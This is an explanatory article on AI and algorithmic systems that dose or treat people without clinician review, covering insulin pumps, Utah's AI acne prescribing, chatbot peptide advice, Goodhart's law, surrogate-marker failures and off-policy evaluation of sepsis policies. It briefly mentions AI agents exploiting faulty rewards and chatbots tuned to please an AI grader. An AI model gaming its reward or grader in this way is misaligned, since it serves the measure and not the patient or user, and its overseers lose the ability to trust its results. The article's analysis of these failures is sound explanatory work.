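# AI systems that adjust the human body without supervision: risks, testing and regulation

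## What it means for an AI to adjust a human body

Computer systems can now set or adjust a person's drug dose, device settings, diet or exercise plan, and can choose which embryo a clinic transfers. In most of medicine such a system advises, and a doctor, nurse or pharmacist decides. In *unsupervised operation*, no qualified person checks an action before it affects the body. (The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which in machine learning means finding patterns in unlabelled data.) Some unsupervised systems have a long record of trials, and others have none.

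People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, can wear an *automated insulin delivery* system, which combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. These systems commonly adjust the dose every five minutes, according to the review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. That is up to 288 adjustments a day, none of which a clinician reviews before the insulin is delivered.

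Since 5 October 2026, patients in Utah have been able to get acne medicine from an app made by Nolla Health, a New York company. The patient scans their face and fills in a medical history. The software then scores the acne, picks a treatment from a list of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026).

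The remaining case involves an AI chatbot that was not designed as a medical system. A woman in New Zealand wanted to inject herself with an unapproved peptide. (Peptides are chains of amino acids; insulin is one, and so are many untested substances sold online.) She told the chatbot that she had a 20 mg vial and some sterile water, and asked it to "write me up a protocol". Madden-Smith (2026), in *$200 got me a vial of peptides in minutes*, doesn't report what dose the chatbot gave or what happened next. Asking AI for this kind of advice may be common. A survey cited in EMARKETER's *1 in 7 peptide users buy from social media sellers* found that 76% of peptide users had asked an AI tool about dosing or mixing, though its respondents included people on prescription weight-loss drugs.

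### Measure, infer, act, measure again

The pump, the app and the chatbot are all part of the same cycle. Something measures the body, something works out what to do, a person or device does it, and the next measurement reflects the result.

The middle step of the cycle can be simple. Control-IQ, Tandem Diabetes Care's pump algorithm, forecasts the wearer's glucose 30 minutes ahead from the sensor readings and the insulin already delivered. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* gives its thresholds in milligrams of glucose per decilitre. If the forecast falls below 112.5, the pump reduces its background flow of insulin, and below 70 it stops the flow. Above 160 it increases the flow. Above 180 it calculates the extra dose that would bring glucose to 110 and gives 60% of it, at most once an hour. If the sensor signal disappears for 20 minutes, the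 algorithm stops adjusting and the pump returns to the wearer's preset rates.

A rule like this, which a system uses to choose an action from its measurements, is called a *policy*. A system that measures the body, acts on it and measures again without waiting for a person is a *closed loop*. Most insulin systems on sale are hybrids. They adjust the background dose in a closed loop, but the wearer still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal. With the iLet, a pump that needs only the wearer's body weight to start, the wearer enters a rough description of the meal instead.

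The pumps are relevant here even though some readers will hesitate to call a handful of thresholds AI. They probably have the longest record of any machine that doses people without a check on each dose, and any more complex policy that takes over the same job will face the same hazards.

Nolla's cycle is far slower. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins, after which patients who are not improving move to a clinician. Nolla also depends on patients to report, so it is not strictly a closed loop. In the peptide case, the person acts as both sensor and pump, typing in how she feels and carrying out the AI's answer herself. Even if the answer is correct, she may still get the dose wrong. In a study that one of its researchers describes in NDTV's *DIY Peptide Injections Are Risky*, 20 people who could research the method online or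 with AI prepared a peptide and injected it into a mannequin. On average, they got fewer than half the steps right.

A system cannot take into account what it does not measure. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The algorithm has no record that her kidneys have failed, so it recommends fluids and an antibiotic. That treatment is reasonable for most patients with sepsis, but it could kill her because of her kidney failure.

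Some systems also learn from the results of their actions. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer trains a policy using the rewards that follow its actions. The *reward* is the number the system is built to increase. A dosing system might earn one point for every glucose reading in the normal range. To find out which doses earn more points, it has to try some whose effect is uncertain, such as slightly more insulin before breakfast. This is called *exploration*, and it is more dangerous here than in a board game because a wrong dose may make the patient faint and fall.

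### Who checks, and when

Discussions of medical AI often confuse how closely a person checks a system's actions with whether the system keeps changing while in use.

Nolla's pilot moves through most of the possible levels of physician review. Physicians review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the pharmacy receives them. In the next stage, the app sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, once a week. Later, a physician reviews a sample of at least 10% each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that no pilot launches without direct human oversight, which is true of this pilot's launch. But once physicians review prescriptions only after they are sent, the app operates unsupervised as defined above, even though every prescription still carries a physician's name.

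A later review is less useful when harm arrives quickly or can't be undone. A patient whose skin reddens can stop using the cream, and a weekly review will catch many such mistakes in time. Too much insulin can become dangerous within hours, and nobody could review 288 doses a day in advance. The pump itself therefore has to protect the patient, through the forecast, the cut-off at 70, the partial correction and the return to preset rates.

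*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that a clinical system should earn its authority in three levels. It first raises alerts, then makes recommendations that a human reviews, and finally may act directly within defined limits under continued supervision. This design assumes that a professional receives the system's output. A chatbot that writes an injection protocol is formally only making a recommendation, but when the reader is a patient injecting herself, no qualified person reviews the protocol before she follows it.

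### Whether the algorithm stands still

Control-IQ's doses vary with the readings, but its maker fixes the thresholds. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* explains that Omnipod 5, another insulin system, recalculates its base rate each time the wearer replaces the pump unit, which happens every 72 hours. The calculation is based on recent insulin use and gives most weight to the last four or five pump units. The same glucose reading can therefore produce a different dose in June than in March. The maker still sets the formula for adapting, and a tester can examine it.

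It is harder to predict how a system will behave if it rewrites its own policy. James Hennessy, a lawyer interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive, warns that software the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves in January might behave quite differently by July, though he is describing a possibility rather than an actual case. One regulatory answer is the *predetermined change control plan*, a list of changes that the FDA authorises in advance and the device maker may then make without a new application. A pump maker might, for example, get permission to retune its forecast on new data as long as a fixed set of tests shows no increase in dangerous lows.

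Even a frozen algorithm can go out of date, because the patients change. The same article points out that emergency room patients since COVID-19 differ from those before it.

Whether a system learns is separate from whether anyone checks its decisions. A fixed rule can run unchecked, as Control-IQ does, and a learning system could work under a doctor who approves every step. A system that learns and runs unchecked is the hardest to justify by testing, because it may change after the tests and nobody is watching its individual decisions closely enough to notice.

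### Doses, patients and healthy people

A drug's *therapeutic range* runs from the smallest dose that works to the dose that begins to poison. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which causes damage over years, while too much can push glucose dangerously low within hours. The range shifts with meals, exercise and illness, so an insulin pump has to keep measuring glucose.

For many of the peptides sold online, nobody knows the safe dose range. In NPR's *Influencers are promoting peptides for better health. What does the science say?* (2026), cell biologist Paul Knoepfler notes that a substance that helps at one dose may be useless or harmful at another, and that most of the research has been in animals or laboratories. A chatbot cannot calculate a safe dose when nobody has run the trials needed to establish one. Emily Hughes of the NZ Drug Foundation told Madden-Smith that AI tools fill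 the gap with information from platforms such as TikTok and Reddit. Users can also get the dose wrong when mixing the peptide, because dissolving the same vial in half as much water doubles the dose at each mark on the syringe. Tim Piatkowski, who researches peptide use at the University of Queensland, hears from people who know they should take "ten" but have to ask what unit that means.

Many people who use these substances are not ill but want to be stronger, look younger or live longer. Interventions on healthy people also include training plans, diets and devices marketed as improving attention. They overlap with what some call "human cultivation", a phrase with no settled meaning. It can refer to growing embryos in a laboratory dish before transfer, to choosing among them, or more loosely to managing a healthy body's development over years.

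The balance of benefit and risk changes when the person is healthy to begin with. Suppose an algorithm chooses a drug that halves the risk of some serious disease and seriously harms 1% of those who take it. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 would otherwise develop the disease, the drug prevents 100 cases and harms 10 people. If the same algorithm chooses the same drug for 1,000 healthy people of whom 5 would otherwise develop the disease, the drug prevents two or three cases and still harms 10 people.

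Treatment and enhancement also differ in what happens if a person does nothing. A person with type 1 diabetes who takes no insulin will die, so the alternative to an imperfect algorithm is dosing by hand, which is also imperfect, whereas a healthy weightlifter can decline an injection and stay healthy. Adults may reasonably accept risks for sport or appearance, but a system that advises them offers less benefit to offset the harm from its mistakes, so it needs better evidence of safety.

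KFF Health News' *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them* describes one such weightlifter, Dylan Meetze, who took the peptide BPC-157 hoping to lift more. He felt ill after the third day and stopped taking it, and he reports months of fatigue and anxiety. This is an *adverse event*, meaning any harm that occurs during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. His account alone cannot establish whether BPC-157 caused his symptoms.

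Embryo selection differs from the other cases because the choice happens only once, and no later turn of the cycle can correct it. The person it affects cannot consent, and the outcome may take decades to appear.

### From the Biostator to Utah

Arnold Kadish built the first closed-loop system for controlling blood glucose in the early 1960s. His machine pumped insulin when blood glucose rose above an upper limit, and glucose or glucagon (a hormone that raises blood glucose) when it fell below a lower one. In 1963 he published a successful trial in one volunteer, according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*. The device was as big as an army backpack and never reached the market, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*.

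In 1974 two groups, Albisser's in Canada and Pfeiffer's in Germany, separately published systems in which a computer controlled the dose of intravenous insulin. Pfeiffer's went on sale in 1977 as the Biostator. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* describes it as the size of a refrigerator, and *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* reports that its bulk and complexity kept it largely in research. Wearable systems became possible only once sensors were accurate enough. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* dates the FDA's approval of the first hybrid closed loop, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, to September 2016 and its approval of Control-IQ to December 2019.

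Autonomous prescribing has moved much faster. Utah's AI policy office, which the legislature created in May 2024, runs a *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme in which a government suspends certain rules for a company that tests a product under agreed conditions. The company Doctronic entered the sandbox in October 2025 with an AI that renews prescriptions a physician has already written but may not change a dose. The Utah Department of Commerce presented the pilot in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Washington Post's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* reported at the time that neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. By October 2026, Nolla's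 app was starting new treatments.

The wearable insulin loop won its first approval 39 years after the Biostator, while Utah went from announcing AI renewals to AI-written prescriptions in about nine months. Part of the difference is that acne cream is much milder than insulin. Another part is the purpose of the sandbox. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence, so some of the evidence comes from patients already using the product.

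### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical research can be done without patients. It can show, for instance, how a system might improve a *surrogate endpoint* but leave the patient worse off. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood glucose, that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as survival.

Testing on past records doesn't put anyone at risk either. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how a new policy would have done. A hospital could estimate what would have happened to last year's sepsis patients if an algorithm had set their fluids, although the records contain little evidence about doses that doctors rarely gave. A developer can try those doses on a *simulated patient*, a computer model of a body, or on a *digital twin*, a model fitted to one person. The results are only as accurate as the model.

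A *randomised controlled trial* assigns people to treatments by chance, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. For example, half the volunteers might wear a pump that sets their doses automatically, while the other half set their own. When an AI has chosen a drug, a gene therapy or an embryo, human testing provides evidence about that choice, but much less about the system's next one.

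A trial's average result can hide differences in how people respond. In a *single-person trial*, or N-of-1 trial, one person switches between treatments in random order, such as two blood-pressure tablets taken in different months. This design suits treatments whose effects start and stop quickly. A system that keeps learning from its user does something similar, but often without randomizing the order.

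In experiments with chatbots, researchers grade the advice that a model gives to volunteers or invented patients, and usually nobody takes the medicine. Supervised public pilots involve real patients and prescriptions, but they exclude many of the people most likely to be harmed. Nolla's pilot, for example, excludes minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. Reports of harm can cover any user and can reveal injuries that researchers did not look for in trials, but they can't show how often an injury happens because they don't count the users who were not harmed.

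## Why improving a measurement can harm the patient

An insulin pump acts on glucose readings, but its wearer cares about keeping their eyesight and not passing out. Glucose is a surrogate for those outcomes or, more generally, a *proxy*. Almost any system that adjusts a body must rely on proxies, because the real outcome comes too late or can't be measured. Patients may then benefit less than the change in the proxy would lead us to expect, and in some well-documented trials patients died because doctors had tried to improve a measurement. These failures have different causes, and the remedy for one can be useless against another.

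### Measured benefit and true benefit

Suppose an app tries out diets on one person and keeps the one that scores best. Let V be a diet's true benefit. The app can measure only M = V + E, where E is an error, such as sensor noise or the effect of a week of unusually good sleep. Assume that V and E are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero with the same spread. If a diet measures 3, then on average half of that score is true benefit and half is error, so its expected true benefit is 1.5.

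For normal distributions in general:

expected V = M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the app tested each diet four times and averaged the results, the variance of the error would fall by three quarters, and a score of 3 would imply a true benefit of 2.4.

The gap between the best option's score and its true benefit grows with the number of options the app searches. Under the original assumptions, the best-scoring of 10 diets will on average score about 2.2 but have a true benefit of about 1.1. The best-scoring of 1,000 will on average score about 4.6 and have a true benefit of about 2.3. The wider search still helps, because the true benefit doubles. But if the app treats the score of 4.6 as the true benefit and accepts a side effect that does 3 units of harm, the user will on average be worse off.

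The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. They started with the worst case, in which all the options are equally good, so searching gains nothing. In their results, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by 0.56 standard deviations of the estimates with two options and by 1.54 with ten. With 30 options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. An app that tested 30 worthless supplements would usually report an impressive score for one of them. The problem is milder when the options differ in quality. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* replaced some faulty figures in the original paper but upheld this finding.

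This doesn't depend on the bell curve. The option with the highest score scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. So if each option's score is right on average, the winner's score is on average too high or, at best, correct.

The standard remedy is to shrink each score towards the value expected before the test, as the formula above does. Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know where to get that expected value. Decades of trials can provide it for a blood-pressure tablet, but there is nothing comparable for most peptides sold online.

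### When large errors are common

Very large errors are almost impossible under a bell curve, but they are often more common in real measurements. Suppose that in one test in 100 the sensor slips and adds 10 units to the score. A diet that measures 3 still has an expected true benefit of 1.5, because a slipped sensor would almost never give so low a number. If a diet measures 10, the sensor almost certainly slipped, so the diet's expected true benefit is zero and the app would do better to pick the one that measures 3.

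Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general result while studying how developers train language models on human ratings. They considered errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true benefit, choosing options with ever higher scores eventually brings no more benefit than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the true benefit has no upper limit, the expected benefit keeps rising. This second result is only partly reassuring in medicine, because there is a limit to how healthy a diet can make anyone.

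Both results assume that the error is independent of the benefit, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. This assumption matters for safety because, with independent errors, accepting only options that score above some threshold can be useless, but on average it can't be worse than picking at random. The search itself selects harmful options only if large errors tend to occur with low or negative benefits.

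A stimulant could produce errors of this kind. Higher doses raise the user's score on an attention test, and they also strain the heart. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when benefit and error are linked. For normal distributions, with C as the covariance (how far V and E move together), the expected true benefit at a high score is roughly:

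M × (Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(E) + 2C)

They stated this for cases where the benefit varies more than the error, and there the multiplier is always positive. When the error varies more, the multiplier can be negative. For example, if the benefit has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so an option that scores 3 is expected to do 0.75 units of harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi also built an example with heavy-tailed errors in which raising the score reduces the true benefit to its minimum.

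### Goodhart's law

These are all versions of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

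Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures by mechanism. The diet example is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happened to raise the score. This occurs with every imperfect measure.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Within the ordinary range, people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, but a person whose pressure falls far enough will collapse. A system that learned only from the ordinary range would have no data about the collapse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

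*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. If a popular health app ranked supplements by their effect on one blood marker, a seller could add an ingredient that improves the marker and does nothing else. Simulated agents that exploit a faulty reward and chatbots tuned to score well with an AI grader fail in related ways.

*Causal* Goodhart is the most important kind for medicine. A measure can predict an outcome without causing it. A thermometer reading predicts how ill a child is, but cooling the thermometer doesn't make the child better. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore distinguish selecting on a measure from intervening on it. A doctor selects by using a marker to identify high-risk patients, and the marker may work well for that. If the doctor intervenes by giving a drug to change the marker, the drug may change it in a way that doesn't help the patient or that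 harms them.

Better measurement reduces the errors in the diet example, but it does not fix a causal failure, in which changing the marker does not improve the patient's health, however accurately the marker is measured.

### Three trials in which the marker improved

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did so. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs openly to find those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned those patients to continue taking a drug, encainide or flecainide, or to take a placebo.

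Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the inactive pill (3.5%). The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats in each patient before the comparison began. A closed-loop system designed to reduce extra beats would therefore have recorded success and continued the treatment. The drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which probably set off lethal rhythms in some hearts already scarred by a heart attack.

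The ACCORD trial, published in 2008, concerned a marker much closer to the disease. HbA1c, the share of a person's haemoglobin with glucose attached, reflects average blood glucose over the previous two or three months. The investigators randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to aim for an HbA1c either below 6% or between 7.0% and 7.9%. The intensive group reached a median of 6.4% and the standard group 7.5%. Intensive treatment reduced non-fatal heart attacks, yet 257 people in that group died, compared with 203 in the other. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years.

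The evidence of harm is weaker than in CAST. The estimated increase in the death rate was 22%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 46%, and nobody has firmly established the cause. Riddle and colleagues examined the trial's data in 2010 and found the excess deaths among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7%, not among those who reached low values. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the analysis can't settle the question. But it suggests that continuing to intensify treatment in patients who don't respond may be more dangerous than low HbA1c itself. A simple dosing algorithm could create this danger because it keeps increasing treatment until the patient reaches the target.

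In intensive care, high blood glucose often accompanies severe illness. A trial at one Belgian hospital in 2001 found that holding glucose near normal saved lives, and many hospitals adopted the practice. NICE-SUGAR, published in 2009, tested it in 6,104 patients across many hospitals. Staff adjusted the insulin with the help of an online algorithm. The target was 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre in one group, roughly what a healthy person has before breakfast, and 180 or less in the other. After 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, against 24.9% of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients. Severe low glucose occurred in 6.8% of the first group and 0.5% of the second.

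Episodes of low blood glucose are an obvious possible cause of the harm, and a closed loop with a better sensor might prevent many of them. That would remove one source of harm, but it would not show that the target is right. Using insulin to force a critically ill patient's glucose to a normal level is different from the regulation that keeps it there in a healthy body.

### When a marker can be trusted

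Surrogates are still useful. Without them, researchers would need many years to learn whether a treatment for a slow disease works, and patients would go without good drugs in the meantime. Some surrogates, including glucose, have also proved reliable.

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), published in 1993, followed 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes aged 13 to 39 for an average of 6.5 years. Half received conventional treatment, and the rest received intensive treatment with more frequent insulin and testing, which kept their HbA1c at about 7% rather than 9%. Intensive treatment cut the risk of developing eye damage by 76% in people who had none at the start, and slowed its progression by 54% in those with mild damage. But it also made severe low glucose about three times as common.

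Glucose was a good surrogate in the DCCT and a poor one in ACCORD because the patients and the outcomes differed. The DCCT patients were young, had type 1 rather than type 2 diabetes, and started from higher glucose. The DCCT investigators mainly counted eye damage, which develops over years of high glucose, while the worrying result in ACCORD was death. Whether a marker is a good surrogate depends on the treatment, the kind of patient and the outcome.

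The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test in 1989. A valid surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to a prediction of the outcome. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The count of extra heartbeats in CAST fails this test badly. Two patients might have equally few extra beats, one because of flecainide and the other naturally, and the first would be at greater risk of death. The treatment affected survival in a way that the count did not capture.

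Prentice's criterion is strict and hard to check. Researchers need trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and no finite trial can prove that a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The criterion is especially demanding for AI. Developers of a pump that gives only insulin can rely on insulin's long record. But when a system can choose among many drugs, doses and combinations, each unfamiliar choice is a new treatment, and evidence that the surrogate was valid for earlier choices does not automatically apply to it.

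### Why bodies are hard to optimise

Rewarding the system for the outcome itself, instead of a surrogate, is impractical for many outcomes because they take too long to appear. The eye damage in the DCCT took years to develop, and by then a pump making 288 adjustments a day would have made hundreds of thousands. Working out which of them mattered would be close to impossible. In practice, the system has to learn from a surrogate that changes sooner.

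Even a dose that the algorithm correctly identified last year may be wrong now, because people age, gain weight, fall ill and become pregnant, and some drugs lose their effect with use. A system that keeps adapting can follow slow changes, but it needs recent data, which are the scarcest and noisiest.

A dosing system that tries a bad dose and destroys a patient's kidneys can't undo the damage and start again, as a chess program can after losing a game. Its exploration therefore has to stop short of the most informative experiments, such as testing doses to find out which are lethal.

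A deeper obstacle to learning what works for one person is that nobody can observe whether a patient who took a tablet and recovered would have recovered without it. Statisticians call this missing result the *counterfactual*. Randomised trials compare groups, so they can estimate a treatment's average effect but not its effect on each patient. Suppose that 70 of 100 treated patients recover, against 50 of 100 untreated ones. The treatment might help 20 people in every 100 and hurt nobody, or it might help 40 and prevent 20 others from recovering. The trial would look the same in both cases. The average alone therefore can't support a claim that an AI can personalise treatment, which requires predicting whom the treatment will help and whom it will harm.

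Software also changes how mistakes spread. If 1,000 doctors treat 100 patients each, and each doctor independently has a 1% chance of following a dangerous rule, about ten doctors will do so, putting about 1,000 patients at risk. If all 100,000 patients instead share one algorithm with the same 1% chance of following a dangerous rule, the expected number at risk is still 1,000, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is at risk and a 1% chance that everyone is. Shared software also lets its maker pool everyone's records to find a fault and then correct it everywhere at once. This helps only if the harm appears before most users have been exposed and someone is monitoring outcomes, since in CAST the heartbeat recordings alone would not have revealed the harm.

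### Does a body have interests its owner doesn't state?

So far the true benefit V has stood for whatever is good for the patient. AI developers often equate this with what the user wants. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that preferences leave out most of the person. The body unconsciously regulates temperature, blood sugar, blood pressure and much else. Miller compares these mechanisms to a thermostat, which has a goal in some sense although it feels nothing, and he calls their goals "embodied values". An AI that considers only what people say or choose would miss an early cancer or a disturbance in the gut's bacteria. In his hardest example, a girl with anorexia says she should not eat today, while her heart and blood salts show that she may soon die.

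Miller is right that stated preferences are a poor guide to safety. Nobody can feel their potassium level, and the woman in New Zealand who asked a chatbot for an injection protocol could state exactly what she wanted without knowing what it might do to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also disputes that preferences adequately represent human values, but its objection doesn't depend on organs having values.

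The further claim, that the body's own regulation shows what is good for the person, is much weaker. After a kidney transplant, the immune system attacks the organ that keeps the patient alive. In most people with type 1 diabetes, it has destroyed the cells that make insulin. Evolution shaped these mechanisms through survival and reproduction in past environments, so they can harm people's health today, and doctors regularly suppress them for good reason. The anorexia case can also be explained without embodied values. The girl's heart readings matter because she could die, and because starvation and illness may be distorting her judgement.

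Miller would let a dying patient's written refusal of treatment override the body's drive to survive, and he leaves open whether AI should directly control drugs or hormones at all. But he suggests that an AI serving the body's interests might need more intrusive sensors, which would not solve the proxy problem. A sensor can measure a potassium level or a heart rhythm, but someone still has to decide whether changing it would help, even when the data are excellent, as the heart rhythm data were in CAST.

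Using a bodily measurement as a limit is easier to justify than using it as a target. Control-IQ, an algorithm for insulin pumps, has a low-glucose cut-off, for example, that applies whatever the rest of the algorithm calculates. A limit like this can prevent a known danger even if a better reading doesn't always mean a healthier person.

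## Tests on past records and simulated patients

Off-policy evaluation and simulated patients both let a developer test a dosing policy without putting anyone at risk. But they can score a policy above experienced doctors for reasons unrelated to the quality of its treatment.

### How old records can score a new policy

The usual method of off-policy evaluation is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. The evaluator goes through each patient's decisions in order. For each one, she takes the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action and divides it by the probability that the clinicians would choose it for a patient in that condition. She then multiplies these ratios together:

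weight = product over all decisions of (new policy's probability of the recorded action / clinicians' probability of it)

To estimate the average outcome under the new policy, the analyst multiplies each patient's outcome by the weight assigned to that patient, adds up the results and divides by the number of patients.

Suppose the new policy always picks a single action for each condition, giving that action probability 1 and all others probability 0. A patient then gets a weight of zero if clinicians chose a different action even once. If clinicians chose the new policy's action 30% of the time, only about 0.24% of records (0.3^5) would match it over five decisions. Of 10,000 patients, about 24 would remain, each with a weight of about 412. One more death among those 24 would raise the estimated death rate by about four percentage points.

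With 13 decisions instead of five, only about one record in six million would match. A pump policy that agreed with 99% of the recorded doses would still match all 288 doses in a day on only about 6% of days. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that insulin is easier in another way, because glucose readings can provide a reward after every dose, whereas a patient's survival provides only one at the end.

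A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. Gottesman and colleagues needed it for their sepsis records because the unweighted methods gave scores many orders of magnitude outside the possible range.

More records would help with the shortage of matches, but not when doctors act on something they don't write down. Suppose 200 patients look identical in the records, but half of them look much sicker at the bedside. Doctors treat the sicker 100, and 40 of them die. They leave the other 100 untreated, and 10 of those die. The death rate under the doctors is therefore 25%. Without treatment, 60 of the sicker group would have died, so the death rate under a policy of never treating anyone would be 35%. Importance sampling would estimate that rate from the untreated patients alone and get 10%.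 Statisticians call the unrecorded severity a *confounder* because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known policy of this kind. Sepsis can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but nobody knows the best doses.

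Researchers trained the AI Clinician on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and grouped blocks with similar measurements into 750 states. Each action combined one of five dose levels for fluids with one of five for vasopressors, which made 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers estimated from the records how often each action moved patients from one state to another, then calculated which policy would earn the highest reward if those estimates were correct.

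The AI policy scored higher than the clinicians under importance sampling. The team also checked it against records of about 80,000 patients from other hospitals. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the AI recommended.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original results a policy of giving no drugs at all also usually scored higher than the clinicians. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method had judged the no-drug policy only on patients who received neither treatment, who were the healthiest. They added that the same bias can't explain the AI policy's score, because that policy gives more vasopressor on average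 than the doctors did.

The explanation for the no-drug result is probably right, but it means that a high score from this method is weak evidence for any policy. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that the same thing has happened in other work on sepsis. The reply rules out the suspicion that the AI had simply learned to withhold treatment, but patients whose treatment matched the AI's choices may still have been healthier than the rest in less obvious ways.

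Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician co-authors, had already measured how few patients such a score can depend on. They trained a similar sepsis policy with 750 states and tested it on 3,855 patients, of whom only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Those 25 were also atypical, having stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

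Komorowski and colleagues had tried to limit the problem by letting the AI choose only among actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But if doctors agreed with the AI exactly 5% of the time, five decisions in a row would match in only about one patient in three million.

Rare actions cause problems in training as well as in testing. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so the training data contain many examples of aggressive treatment ending badly and almost none of treatment being withheld. When the group gave another algorithm control of only intubation (putting a breathing tube into the windpipe), it intubated patients much more often than doctors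 did. It could identify patients who needed help, but intubation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared once the group added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

The policies were also unstable. The group sorted patients into 100 states, trained a policy, and then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices, although the patients and the algorithm were the same. When recommendations conflicted, there was no clear way to tell from the records which, if any, was best for the patient.

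Lower death rates among patients who received close to the recommended dose are also weak evidence that a policy works. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the difference between the given and recommended doses for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Both graphs had the same U-shape, with the fewest deaths where the two doses were close. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so deaths rise with distance from the recommended dose under almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses.

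Some of the criticism went too far. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the software recommended no treatment. Their version used one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that one patient's chart from a different model proves little about theirs.

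The AI Clinician's team also accepted that its four-hour blocks of patient data were "quite coarse". Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor. The record for that block may then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, from which an algorithm could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. The team wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to control doses in a closed loop.

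### Teaching it to avoid obvious mistakes

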